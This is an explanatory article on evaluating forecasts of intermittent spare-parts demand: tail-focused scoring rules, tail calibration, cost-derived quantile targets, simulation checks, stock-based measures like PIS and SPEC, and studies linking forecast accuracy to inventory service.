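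With this weight, two forecasts that agree above the threshold t get the same score however much they differ below it. A user who cares about both regions can choose a weight of 1 below the threshold and 2 above it, which is the same as adding the ordinary CRPS to the threshold-weighted one. The user, rather than the forecaster, should choose the weight, and should do so before seeing any scores. *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions* (Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues, 2019) reports a simulation in which the ranking of forecasters changed as the threshold rose. A forecaster could therefore have moved up a place by publishing only the results for the highest thresholds.

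Differences between forecasts remain small even with threshold weighting. In the running example with t = 20, the true distribution has an expected score of 2.05, and a forecast that rules out any demand above 20 scores 2.14, only 4% worse. As with the ordinary CRPS, the expected penalty for a wrong forecast depends on the squared errors in its probabilities, though only from t upwards, and squaring small errors makes them tiny. The expected difference between these two forecasts would take about 216 months, or 18 years, to reach twice its standard error. Squaring also removes the direction of the error, so a forecaster who doubles the probability of exceeding every level above 20 has the same expected score as one who sets all those probabilities to zero.

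When the threshold t is very high, short tests again favour thin-tailed forecasts. If no outcome in the test exceeds t, a forecast that gives zero probability to demand above t gets the best score. In the running example with t = 100, about 90% of two-year tests contain no outcome above t.

### Scaled scores for series of different sizes

Volatile series dominate an average CRPS, and Bolin and Wallin designed the scaled CRPS to prevent this. Ólafsdóttir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, give its formula, which with lower values better is

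E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ log E|X − X′|

X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term measures the forecast's distance from the outcome relative to its spread. The first term alone would reward very wide forecasts, so the second term penalizes width. Measuring everything in units 100 times smaller leaves the first term unchanged and adds 2.3 to every forecast's score, so the differences between forecasts stay the same.

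The scaled CRPS needs care on series with many zeros. A forecast that puts all its probability on zero has no spread, so the formula divides by zero. A forecast with a 99% chance of zero and a 1% chance of 10 units scores −0.3 in a month without demand and 49 in a month with an order for 10. The score is still proper, but one order can outweigh more than a hundred months without demand.

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues apply the same scaling to the threshold-weighted CRPS. They were motivated by forecasts of extreme rainfall over a region where some places get much heavier storms than others. Drains and bridges in each place are built for local storms, so accurate forecasts matter equally everywhere, but the unscaled threshold-weighted CRPS would mostly reflect the wettest places. Their scaled version removes the effect of scale only in the range the user marks as extreme, which they consider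 sufficient when only extremes matter.

### Wrong tails can score almost perfectly

Weighting and scaling do not remove a more basic limit. Taillardat and colleagues proved that, whatever the true distribution, a forecast with the wrong kind of tail can have an expected weighted CRPS arbitrarily close to the best possible. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, extended this result to every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores.

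The proof is short. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail, and let the forecast F be a mixture that draws from H with a small probability λ and from G otherwise. Far enough out, F has the tail of H however small λ is. As before, S(P, Q) is the expected score of forecast P when outcomes follow Q. If outcomes followed F, then

(1 − λ) · S(F, G) + λ · S(F, H) = S(F, F) ≤ S(G, F) = (1 − λ) · S(G, G) + λ · S(G, H)

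The inequality holds because the rule is proper. Properness also means that S(F, H) is at least S(H, H). Substituting that and rearranging gives

S(F, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [S(G, H) − S(H, H)]

The bracket does not depend on λ, so the right-hand side shrinks to zero with λ.

For the running example, let H be a Pareto distribution that starts at 10 units and has a tail exponent of 1.5, and give it a weight of λ = 0.001 in a mixture with the true distribution. The mixture has infinite variance and assigns an order above 10,000 units about 30,000 times the correct probability. Yet its expected CRPS is only 0.000008 above the best possible value of 5.33. Its logarithmic score can't be worse than the true distribution's by more than 0.001 in any month, because its density is everywhere at least 99.9% of the true density.

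This is consistent with properness, which guarantees that no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, but not that a bad forecast scores worse by any particular amount. The CRPS is strictly proper, so the mixture's expected score is worse than the true distribution's, but only by eight millionths of a unit.

Using several scoring rules together doesn't help. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) proved in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* that a collection of rules can keep all forecasts with overly heavy tails a fixed distance from the truth only if some differences between the rules' expected scores grow without limit. Such a collection could show whether a tail was right or wrong, but it couldn't usefully rank two imperfect forecasts.

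### Do scores still help to separate tails?

Ólafsdóttir and colleagues reply that the negative results concern properties of a distribution at infinity, such as the tail exponent, which most users don't need. An engineer, for example, wants the distribution of next year's highest water level, and can fit and score it like any other distribution. They add that a similar problem affects ordinary properties such as variance. Mixing in a very small share of a suitable distribution can raise a forecast's variance to any level while barely changing its expected score, but nobody concludes from this that scores are useless for forecasts of volatile quantities.

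Their best point is that a demand history may contain no data from the tail. With λ = 0.001, ten years of monthly demand would contain no draw from the Pareto part 89% of the time, and no method could detect that part in those histories. Brehmer and Strokorb partly agree, noting that practitioners often use the tail exponent only as a step towards estimating a high quantile or the average loss beyond it, and that these quantities are easier to score.

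The case for the logarithmic score rests on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If one of two candidate distributions is true, the most powerful test between them compares their total log densities, and therefore their logarithmic scores. Lerch and colleagues tested this with normal outcomes and a competing forecast that had heavier tails. When they focused on the extreme tail, Diebold–Mariano tests with the unweighted logarithmic score detected the better forecast much more often than tests with weighted scores.

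The running example gives a similar result. Distinguishing the true distribution from one that doubles all the probabilities above 20 units takes about 181 months of data with the logarithmic score and about 216 with the threshold-weighted CRPS. If the competing forecast instead assigns zero probability to demand above 20 units, its logarithmic score becomes infinite the first time such demand occurs, which takes about ten months on average.

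The theorem assumes that one candidate is true, but in practice none is. In a second experiment, Lerch and colleagues compared two imperfect forecasts on samples of 100 heavy-tailed outcomes. The ordinary CRPS favored the better forecast more often than the logarithmic score did, and the weighted scores favored the worse one more often as the threshold rose. So the logarithmic score is a sensible first choice when every forecast comes with a density, but the evidence doesn't show that it is generally the best at distinguishing forecasts by their tails.

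Scores have a stronger record for fitting tails than for judging them. When Wessel and colleagues trained their wind models on the threshold-weighted CRPS instead of weighting by outcome, forecasts of extremes improved at various thresholds. Forecasts of ordinary winds got worse, though combining models reduced the decline. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which evaluates predictive distributions with proper scoring rules, acknowledges that forecasts with similar scores may have different tails and that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

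### Tail calibration

Allen and colleagues suggest checking directly whether extremes occur as often, and are as large, as a forecast implies. The first check is the occurrence ratio for a high threshold t:

(number of outcomes above t) / (sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t)

A value of 1 is ideal, and a value of 2 means that extremes were twice as common as forecast. The second check covers severity. For each outcome y above t, calculate

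z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

For an outcome above the threshold t, z is the share of the forecast's probability above t that lies between t and the outcome. If the forecast gets the sizes of these outcomes right, the z values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of them are below 0.5.

The combined check divides the number of outcomes above t whose z is at most u by the same sum of forecast probabilities. A forecast is probabilistically tail calibrated if, for every u between 0 and 1, the expected version of this ratio approaches u as t approaches the highest possible outcome.

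Both checks are necessary. The forecaster who doubles the probability of every outcome above 20 units gets the relative sizes exactly right but has an occurrence ratio of 0.5.

To see the method at work, suppose a forecaster for the running example gets the 60% chance of zero right and the mean right, but assumes that positive demand follows an exponential distribution. The expected CRPS is only 0.2% above the best possible. These are the long-run results of the checks:

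| Threshold | True chance of exceeding it | Forecast chance | Occurrence ratio | Share of z values below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.8% | 11.9% | 0.82 | 48% |
| 50 | 2.2% | 1.9% | 1.12 | 35% |
| 100 | 0.43% | 0.09% | 4.6 | 25% |

At a threshold of 20 units, the forecast slightly overstates the risk of an extreme order. At 100 units, extreme orders occur 4.6 times as often as forecast, and three quarters of them are larger than the forecast's median for orders above that threshold. The CRPS barely reflects this underestimation.

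One rainfall forecast can have a better CRPS than another but a less accurate tail. Allen and colleagues compared two ways of correcting forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe, one based on a logistic distribution and the other on a generalized extreme value distribution, which allows a heavier tail. The logistic version's CRPS was about 1% better, but its tail was much too light. The extreme value version looked well calibrated in the plots but did not pass every formal test. The severity test gave a p-value of 0.01 at 10 mm of rain, and the occurrence test gave 0.04 at 15 mm. These tests also assume that rainfall is independent between neighbouring stations and successive days, which is seldom true.

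The checks need many extreme outcomes. The rainfall study had 81,548 forecasts, of which roughly 400 would have been for days above the highest threshold, and the simulations used a million observations each. For the part in the running example, a planner would need about 4,700 months of data to see 20 orders above 100 units. Two years of data on 200 similar parts would be enough, but each part would need its own threshold if typical demand differs between them.

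Tail calibration also does not measure which forecast is more useful. A forecaster who reports the same long-run distribution every month can be perfectly calibrated in the tail without anticipating any extreme month. The evaluator still needs a proper score to reward forecasts based on better information.

### Scoring only the largest observations

In March 2026, Bladt and Øhlenschlæger (2026), in *Scoring Rules with Normalized Upper Order Statistics for Tail Inference*, proposed a way to rank forecasts by tail exponent despite the negative results. They score the shape of the tail instead of the whole distribution:

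1. Take the k largest observations and divide each by the next largest one, which serves as the threshold.
2. Replace each forecast with the Pareto distribution that has the forecast's tail exponent and starts at 1.
3. Average the logarithmic scores of the k ratios, and repeat for a range of values of k.

For a ratio r and an exponent α, the score is (α + 1) log r − log α. Suppose the threshold is 20 and the four larger observations are 24, 30, 45 and 100. Dividing them by the threshold gives ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 2.25 and 5, whose logarithms average 0.752. The average score is 1.50 for an exponent of 1 and 1.91 for an exponent of 3, so the heavier tail fits better because its score is lower. The average score is lowest at α = 1/0.752 = 1.33, which is the Hill estimate.

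The proof above does not apply to this method because the threshold rises as the sample grows. If one observation in a thousand comes from a heavier tail, such observations eventually make up nearly all of the k largest values, though this can take a very large sample. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger simulated data with a true exponent of 1 and scored four candidates between 0.67 and 1.25. With 1,000 observations, the correct candidate did not reliably score best. With 100,000, it always did for one type of distribution, but for another it did so only when k was a small share of the sample.

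They also applied the method to 1,340 injury claims from American car insurance. Exponents of 1 and 1.25 tied for first place. The difference matters to an insurer because the expected claim is infinite with an exponent of 1 and finite with 1.25.

Zeros cause no difficulty here because they are never among the largest observations. But the method requires a power-law tail, so its exponent isn't meaningful for the lognormal demand in the running example. It also doesn't check how often extremes occur. Two forecasts with the same exponent get the same score even if one assigns a disaster ten times the probability that the other does, so the occurrence ratio is still needed.

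A planner cannot feasibly check tail calibration or score forecasts on the largest observations for a single spare part with a few years of history. The planner can instead score the 90% quantile, or a somewhat higher one if stock policy requires it, and pool similar parts to learn about rarer outcomes.

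## Test the chosen metric before relying on it

A metric can suit the planner's purpose but still fail on the data because the test is too short or one odd series dominates the average. Five checks reveal most of these problems. The evaluator should run them before looking at the methods' scores, because an evaluator who has seen the scores may be tempted to keep whichever metric favours the preferred method.

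### Derive the target from the decision

Suppose each missing unit costs c₁, each surplus unit costs c₂, and the planner stocks s units. One more unit adds c₂ to the cost if demand is at or below s, and saves c₁ if demand is above it. Raising the stock by a small amount δ therefore changes the expected cost by

δ × [c₂ · P(Y ≤ s) − c₁ · P(Y > s)]

The cost is lowest where this change is zero, which gives

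P(Y ≤ s) = c₁ / (c₁ + c₂)

If a shortage costs nine times as much as a surplus, the right-hand side is 9/10, so the planner needs the 90% quantile, which is 19.6 units in the running example.

| Cost of a missing unit, relative to a surplus unit | Quantile | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 10 |
| 9 | 90% | 19.6 |
| 19 | 95% | 31.6 |
| 99 | 99% | 71.0 |

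The expected cost equals (c₁ + c₂) times the quantile score at that level, so a lower score means a lower expected cost. With a surplus cost of $1 and a shortage cost of $9, stocking 19.6 units costs $35 a month on average, stocking the mean of 6.6 costs $43, and stocking nothing costs $59. *Quantile forecast discrimination ability and value* (2015) describes the same link between costs and quantiles for electricity traders' bids and grid operators' reserves.

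The surplus cost depends on what happens to unsold units. If a $500 part costs $10 a month to store and a shortage costs $90, the ratio of shortage cost to surplus cost is 9 as long as the part keeps its value. If the part becomes worthless after a month, the surplus cost is at least $500 and the planner should stock none. For a part that takes six months to arrive, the planner needs the 90% quantile of six-month demand. This is well below six times the one-month quantile of 19.6, because very large orders rarely arrive every month.

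This step fails if nobody can say what decision the forecast supports. It also fails if costs aren't proportional to the number of units, for example when one missing part grounds an aircraft and a second adds no further cost. In that case, no fixed quantile is right. *Demand Forecasting of Individual Probability Density Functions with Machine Learning* (2020) gives the general solution, which is to write down the full cost function and find the number that minimizes its expected value under the predictive distribution.

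A rough cost ratio is often enough. If the planner knows only that it lies between 4 and 19, the evaluator can score the 80%, 90% and 95% quantiles. If one method scores best at all three, a more precise ratio is unlikely to change the choice.

### Score some deliberately simple forecasts

The evaluator next scores forecasts that take no skill: zero in every period, the historical mean, and the empirical distribution, which treats all past values as equally likely. For the planner who wants the 90% quantile, the historical 90% quantile should beat both zero and the historical mean. If it doesn't, the metric may target something other than the 90% quantile.

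Bai and Chu found this problem in real data. On online retail sales, the all-zero forecast had a MASE of 1.84, compared with 2.41 for their own model and 2.08 for TSB, a variant of Croston's method that lowers its forecast while demand is absent. The all-zero forecast also had the best MASE on the car parts and the Royal Air Force parts. They therefore report MASE but don't base decisions on it.

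A simple forecast can also win for a good reason. When more than 90% of outcomes are zero, for example, zero is the best forecast under the 90% quantile score. To tell the methods apart, the evaluator then needs to score a higher quantile or total demand over longer periods. Similarly, *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* points out that no method can truly beat the naive forecast on a random walk, a series whose changes are unpredictable, so any method that appears to do so has been lucky.

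The evaluator can tell the two cases apart by working out the best forecast for a distribution like the data, as in the running example. If zero is the best forecast under the metric but not for the decision, the metric is wrong.

### Simulate data with a known answer

In a simulation the evaluator knows the true distribution and can check how often the metric recognises it:

1. Fit a plausible distribution to the history of similar series.
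2. Draw 1,000 artificial test sets, each as long as the real one.
3. Score the true forecast and a few wrong ones on every set.
4. Record the average scores and how often each wrong forecast wins.

With 1,000 sets, the estimated share of wins is accurate to within about three percentage points. The table gives results for the running example, in which the wrong forecasts are too low. The test compares a forecast of 10 with the true quantile of 19.6 at the 90% level, and a forecast of 31.6 with the true quantile of 71.0 at the 99% level.

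| Months tested | 90% quantile score: 10 beats 19.6 | 99% quantile score: 31.6 beats 71.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 28% | 44% |
| 60 | 16% | 24% |
| 120 | 7% | 12% |
| 240 | 2% | 4% |

In a two-year test of one part, half the correct stock level therefore scores better than the correct level more than a quarter of the time. At the 99% level, the test is little better than chance. Testing ten similar parts for two years gives 240 months of data, which makes both comparisons reliable if demand is independent across parts.

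If the true forecast loses to another forecast even in very long simulated tests, the metric is not consistent for the target and the evaluator should replace it. If the true forecast wins in long tests but often loses in short ones, the metric is sound but the short test has too little data. The evaluator can then pool series, extend the test or choose a less extreme quantile.

When errors are skewed, as they are for intermittent demand, the average difference between two methods can favor one method while the typical difference favors the other. Ebrahim and colleagues warn of this in the TimesFM-3 simulation, where they report both the mean MASE and a "pseudo-median" of the differences between two methods, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of differences. They also estimate that, with 200 simulated series per setting, a difference in MASE has a standard error of about 2%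 of the mean, so much smaller differences could be noise.

The fitted distribution is a guess, especially in the tail, so it is worth repeating the simulation with a heavier tail, such as a log standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1. If the true forecast then loses much more often, the test is adequate only when extreme orders are as rare as the evaluator assumed.

### Remove the most influential data

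The evaluator now scores the actual methods and checks how much their ranking depends on a few observations. For two methods on one series, the evaluator only needs to list the difference between their scores in each period. If one difference in the winner's favour is larger than the total difference, removing that period reverses the ranking. In the earlier sample with one outcome of 1,000, a forecast of 20 beat a forecast of 10 by 9,800 in total squared error, but the large outcome alone contributed 19,700.

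For a collection of series, the evaluator should also recompute the ranking without the series that has the smallest scaling factor, usually the one that varies least. If the ranking reverses, the scaling needs to be fixed. If a genuine large order decides the ranking, it should stay in the final score, with a note that the result depends on it.

Changing how scores are combined can change which model ranks first, just as removing data can. Chin and colleagues found that a weighted moving average had the lowest error on their spare parts when they calculated a ratio for each part and averaged the ratios. Pre-trained models did best when they added up the errors of all parts before dividing. They kept the version that matched the parts in their order records and reported that choice.

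### Report bias and the cases without a score

No single accuracy metric shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Wallström and Segerstedt (2010), in *Evaluation of forecasting error measurements and techniques for intermittent demand*, therefore conclude that evaluators need several complementary measures. For forecasts of the mean, the simplest check for bias is the total forecast divided by total demand. For forecasts of the 90% quantile, it is the share of outcomes above the forecast, which should be about 10%.

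Both need plenty of data. Over two years, total demand in the running example has a standard deviation of 49% of its mean, so an unbiased forecast can easily look far too high or too low. For the combined demand of 200 similar, independent parts, the standard deviation is 3.5% of the mean. Even when the quantile forecast is correct, demand never exceeds it in 8% of two-year tests.

The report should also give the number of series without a valid score and the reason, for example "MASE on 4,650 of 5,000 parts; 350 had a constant history". Software often fills such gaps without warning. Chin and colleagues logged and counted every failed forecast instead of substituting a simple one. On the Royal Air Force parts, six of their seven deep-learning methods therefore received no rank. Five had valid forecasts for only some of the series, and the sixth was unstable. With substitution, all six would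 have received ranks based partly on the substitute forecasts.

Many missing scores count as a failure even if the remaining scores look good, because the series that can't be scored are usually the sparsest.

### Periods in stock

Adding up the errors shows the overall bias but not its timing. A delivery that arrives months before the order it was meant for leaves a total error of zero, although the part sat on the shelf the whole time. The periods-in-stock measure takes timing into account by treating each forecast as a delivery to an imaginary warehouse and each demand as a withdrawal. Kourentzes (2014), in *On Intermittent Demand Model Optimisation and Selection*, gives the formula

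PIS = Σᵢ Σⱼ (fⱼ − yⱼ)

where i runs over all periods and j from the first period to i. The inner sum is the stock at the end of period i, and it can be negative. Deep and Shallow's *forecast error measures intermittent demand* (2020) quotes the case of a forecast of one unit a day for three days without demand. The stock is 1, then 2, then 3, so PIS is 6. A positive value means surplus stock and a negative one means unmet demand.

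*Evaluation of forecasting techniques and forecast errors with focus on intermittent demand* tested four forecasting methods on almost 18 months of a manufacturer's data. The thesis found that the sum of errors could make a forecast look unbiased when PIS and the share of unmet demand both showed bias. It recommends reporting PIS and the share of unmet demand together for short series.

PIS can also miss errors, because surpluses and shortages cancel. If demand over four periods is 0, 0, 4 and 0, a forecast of 2, 0, 0 and 0 has a PIS of zero, although it covers only half the demand. PIS is also very noisy. Over two years of the running example, always forecasting zero gives an average PIS of about −2,000. Forecasting the correct mean gives an average of zero, but with a standard deviation of about 1,100.

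PIS is not a good target for fitting models either. Kourentzes used five criteria to fit forecasting methods to 3,000 series of car parts, and minimizing the absolute value of PIS gave the worst average rank. He also notes that PIS can still favour zero forecasts when demand is very sparse. For example, a zero forecast has a perfect PIS in a test period with no demand.

### Stock-keeping-oriented prediction error costs

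Martin, Spitzer and Kühl (2020), in *A New Metric for Lumpy and Intermittent Demand Forecasts*, used the imaginary warehouse to define a cost measure, stock-keeping-oriented prediction error costs (SPEC). In each period, every unit of unmet demand costs α₁ times the number of periods it has been waiting, and every unit in stock costs α₂ times the number of periods it has been there. SPEC is the total cost divided by the number of periods. Surplus and shortage both add to the cost, so they can't cancel each other out.

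The table shows scores for four forecasts of the series 0, 0, 4, 0. It includes SPEC twice, once with shortages weighted three times as heavily as surpluses (α₁ = 0.75, α₂ = 0.25) and once with the weights swapped.

| Forecast | MAE | PIS | SPEC, shortages cost more | SPEC, surpluses cost more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 0, 0 (one period early) | 2.0 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (the mean) | 1.5 | 2 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
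| 0, 0, 0, 4 (one period late) | 2.0 | −4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | −8 | 2.25 | 0.75 |

With the forecast of zero, four units are missing in period 3, which adds 4 × 0.75 = 3 to the penalty. In period 4 they have been missing for two periods, which adds 4 × 0.75 × 2 = 6. Dividing the total of 9 by four periods gives the score of 2.25.

MAE ranks the forecast of zero first and treats early and late deliveries alike. When shortages cost more, SPEC ranks the early delivery first and the forecast of zero last. When the weights are swapped, it ranks the late delivery first and the mean last. Martin and colleagues recommend choosing the weights to match the business, and their plots of SPEC against the weights show at which weights one model overtakes another.

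They also compared SPEC with estimated costs for car parts and found a correlation of 0.96, compared with −0.02 for MAE. They calculated those costs from typical values for forecasting mistakes instead of taking them from company accounts, so some of the agreement is probably built in and the support is weaker than it seems.

The waiting times make SPEC very sensitive to small, persistent errors. If a forecast is one unit too high in each of n periods without demand, its SPEC is α₂(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, so doubling the test length nearly quadruples the score. *Reframing demand forecasting* used SPEC with equal weights on 516 series of daily demand for car-industry products. Two of its models had almost the same scaled error on order sizes, 0.576, but their median SPECs were 122 and 48,807. A real planner would see the stock growing and stop ordering, but SPEC and PIS are both calculated as if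 the deliveries continued.

### The spare-parts study

In September 2026, Chin and colleagues tested directly whether more accurate forecasts lead to better service. The logistics contractor in their study serves 41 fleets of equipment, and an order counts as filled only if every part on it is available. The researchers used each of their 38 methods to set stock levels under a common policy, then replayed 20,330 real orders.

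Methods with lower errors tended to fill fewer orders. The correlation between the methods' accuracy ranks and service ranks was −0.555 (95% confidence interval −0.78 to −0.26). The table shows eight of the methods. ADIDA forecasts from totals over longer periods, and Moirai is a pre-trained model like Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM.

| Method | Accuracy rank | MASE, as the study defines it | Orders filled | Stock relative to the naive forecast |
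|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted moving average | 1 | 0.80 | 56% | 0.96 |
| Chronos-Bolt-small | 3 | 0.90 | 57% | 0.54 |
| TimesFM | 8 | 1.04 | 54% | 0.37 |
| Naive | 11 | 1.15 | 63% | 1.00 |
| TSB | 15 | 1.51 | 79% | 1.22 |
| Moirai | 34 | 3.32 | 72% | 1.38 |
| Croston | 35 | 3.38 | 86% | 1.42 |
| ADIDA | 37 | 3.55 | 91% | 1.49 |

Chin and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to the direction of bias. In a sample of 500 parts, Croston's method forecast 8.9 units too many per part over twelve months, and TimesFM forecast 8.3 too few. The stock policy covers seven months of demand, so over-forecasting by one unit a month raises the stock target by seven units, which act as extra safety stock.

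Chin and colleagues then corrected the bias inside Chronos-2, which rescales each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For these parts, the mean is close to zero because most months have no demand. They instead used the mean and standard deviation of the months with demand, without retraining the model. The average bias shrank from −2.52 to −0.10, and the share of completely filled orders rose from 54% to 63%. A simpler measure, the share of months in which a part's demand was fully met, averaged across parts, rose from 77.5% to 92.0%. MASE got worse, from 0.831 to 0.948, so a team that selected models by MASE would have rejected the correction. However, the corrected model still led to no more filled orders than the naive forecast.

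### How far the result reaches

The accuracy metric causes part of the negative correlation. For each part, the study's MASE divides the absolute error on one six-month total by the error of a reference forecast over the same six months. The reference forecast is based on the last three months of training data. If it is exactly right, the error goes into the average undivided. For a part with 90% zeros and independent months, all nine months are zero 39% of the time. The score is then the number of units forecast, which heavily penalises methods that always forecast some demand. The ranks hardly changed when Chin and colleagues used other naive forecasts as the reference, but every version used absolute error, while the stock formula needs a forecast of the mean. The study therefore shows that choosing a metric with the wrong target is dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence against accuracy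 metrics in general.

The stock policy matters too. It sets the stock target to

μ̂(L + R) + z · σ̂ · √(L + R)

where μ̂ and σ̂ are the forecast mean and standard deviation of monthly demand, L is the delivery time of six months, R is the one month between reviews, and z is a safety factor from the normal distribution. Normal distributions fit such demand badly. In the running example, for a single month, the formula gives 20 units for an 80% target, where 10 would do, and 44 units for a 99% target, where the planner needs 71.

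The pattern persisted when quantiles of each method's predictive distribution replaced the normal approximation. On the simpler service measure, the correlation strengthened from −0.59 to −0.70. But when each method used the safety factor that minimized its own costs, the correlation on complete orders weakened to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.09). A company that tunes its safety stock after choosing a forecasting method can therefore expect a weaker conflict between accuracy and service.

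Higher service also came with more stock. ADIDA filled 91% of orders with four times as much stock as TimesFM. For the Chronos-2 correction, the study reports that forecasts rose by a factor of about 1.4 in a related run. It doesn't measure the extra stock, but an experiment with TimesFM suggests how large it could be. Multiplying TimesFM's forecasts by 1.39 removed most of the bias and raised the simpler service measure from 64% to 68%, but increased the value of the stock by 76%. However, TSB filled more orders than Moirai with less stock, so the amount of stock doesn't fully explain the differences in service.

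The pattern also depends on the data. The correlation was −0.17 on the Royal Air Force parts and +0.36 on monthly Walmart sales, where only about 5% of the test months were zero. *Better Forecasts or More Appropriate Stock Control Policies?* (Theodorou and Spiliotis, 2023) used the same Walmart data and found that better accuracy generally lowered inventory costs, but that improving the stock policy could save more.

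*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) compared seven forecasting methods in 48 simulated scenarios of demand for truck parts. Croston's method had the lowest total cost despite an MAE of 0.52, against 0.43 for the two most accurate methods. Within scenarios, the correlation between error and cost averaged −0.16 for MAE and −0.06 for RMSE, so a method's error barely predicted its cost. But random forest, one of the two methods with the lowest MAE, cost only about 1% more than Croston's. Fukuhara and colleagues also used a stock policy based on the normal distribution and gave all parts the same price and delivery time.

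### Costs that hold only for one policy

These results support the common objection that cost-based measures are valid only for the costs and stock policy the evaluator assumed. *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance* (Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2025) says that the link between accuracy and inventory performance may be weak and depends on the products, the policy and the expenses. A method that wins with monthly reviews could lose with weekly ones, and in the small table above, the winner under SPEC changes when the weights change.

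The objection is correct, but it also applies to ordinary metrics. Choosing MAE for a stock decision, for example, amounts to assuming a cost ratio of 1. A stated ratio can at least be corrected, and the evaluator can vary it over its plausible range and report where the winner changes.

A simulation of the company's actual stock policy captures details that simple metrics miss, such as delivery times and orders for several parts. But it takes more work, and its results no longer apply when the policy changes. For the planner in the running example, the 90% quantile score is the better main metric because it depends only on the cost ratio. Replaying past orders through the simulation is a useful final check on the two or three best methods, with the safety stock tuned separately for each.
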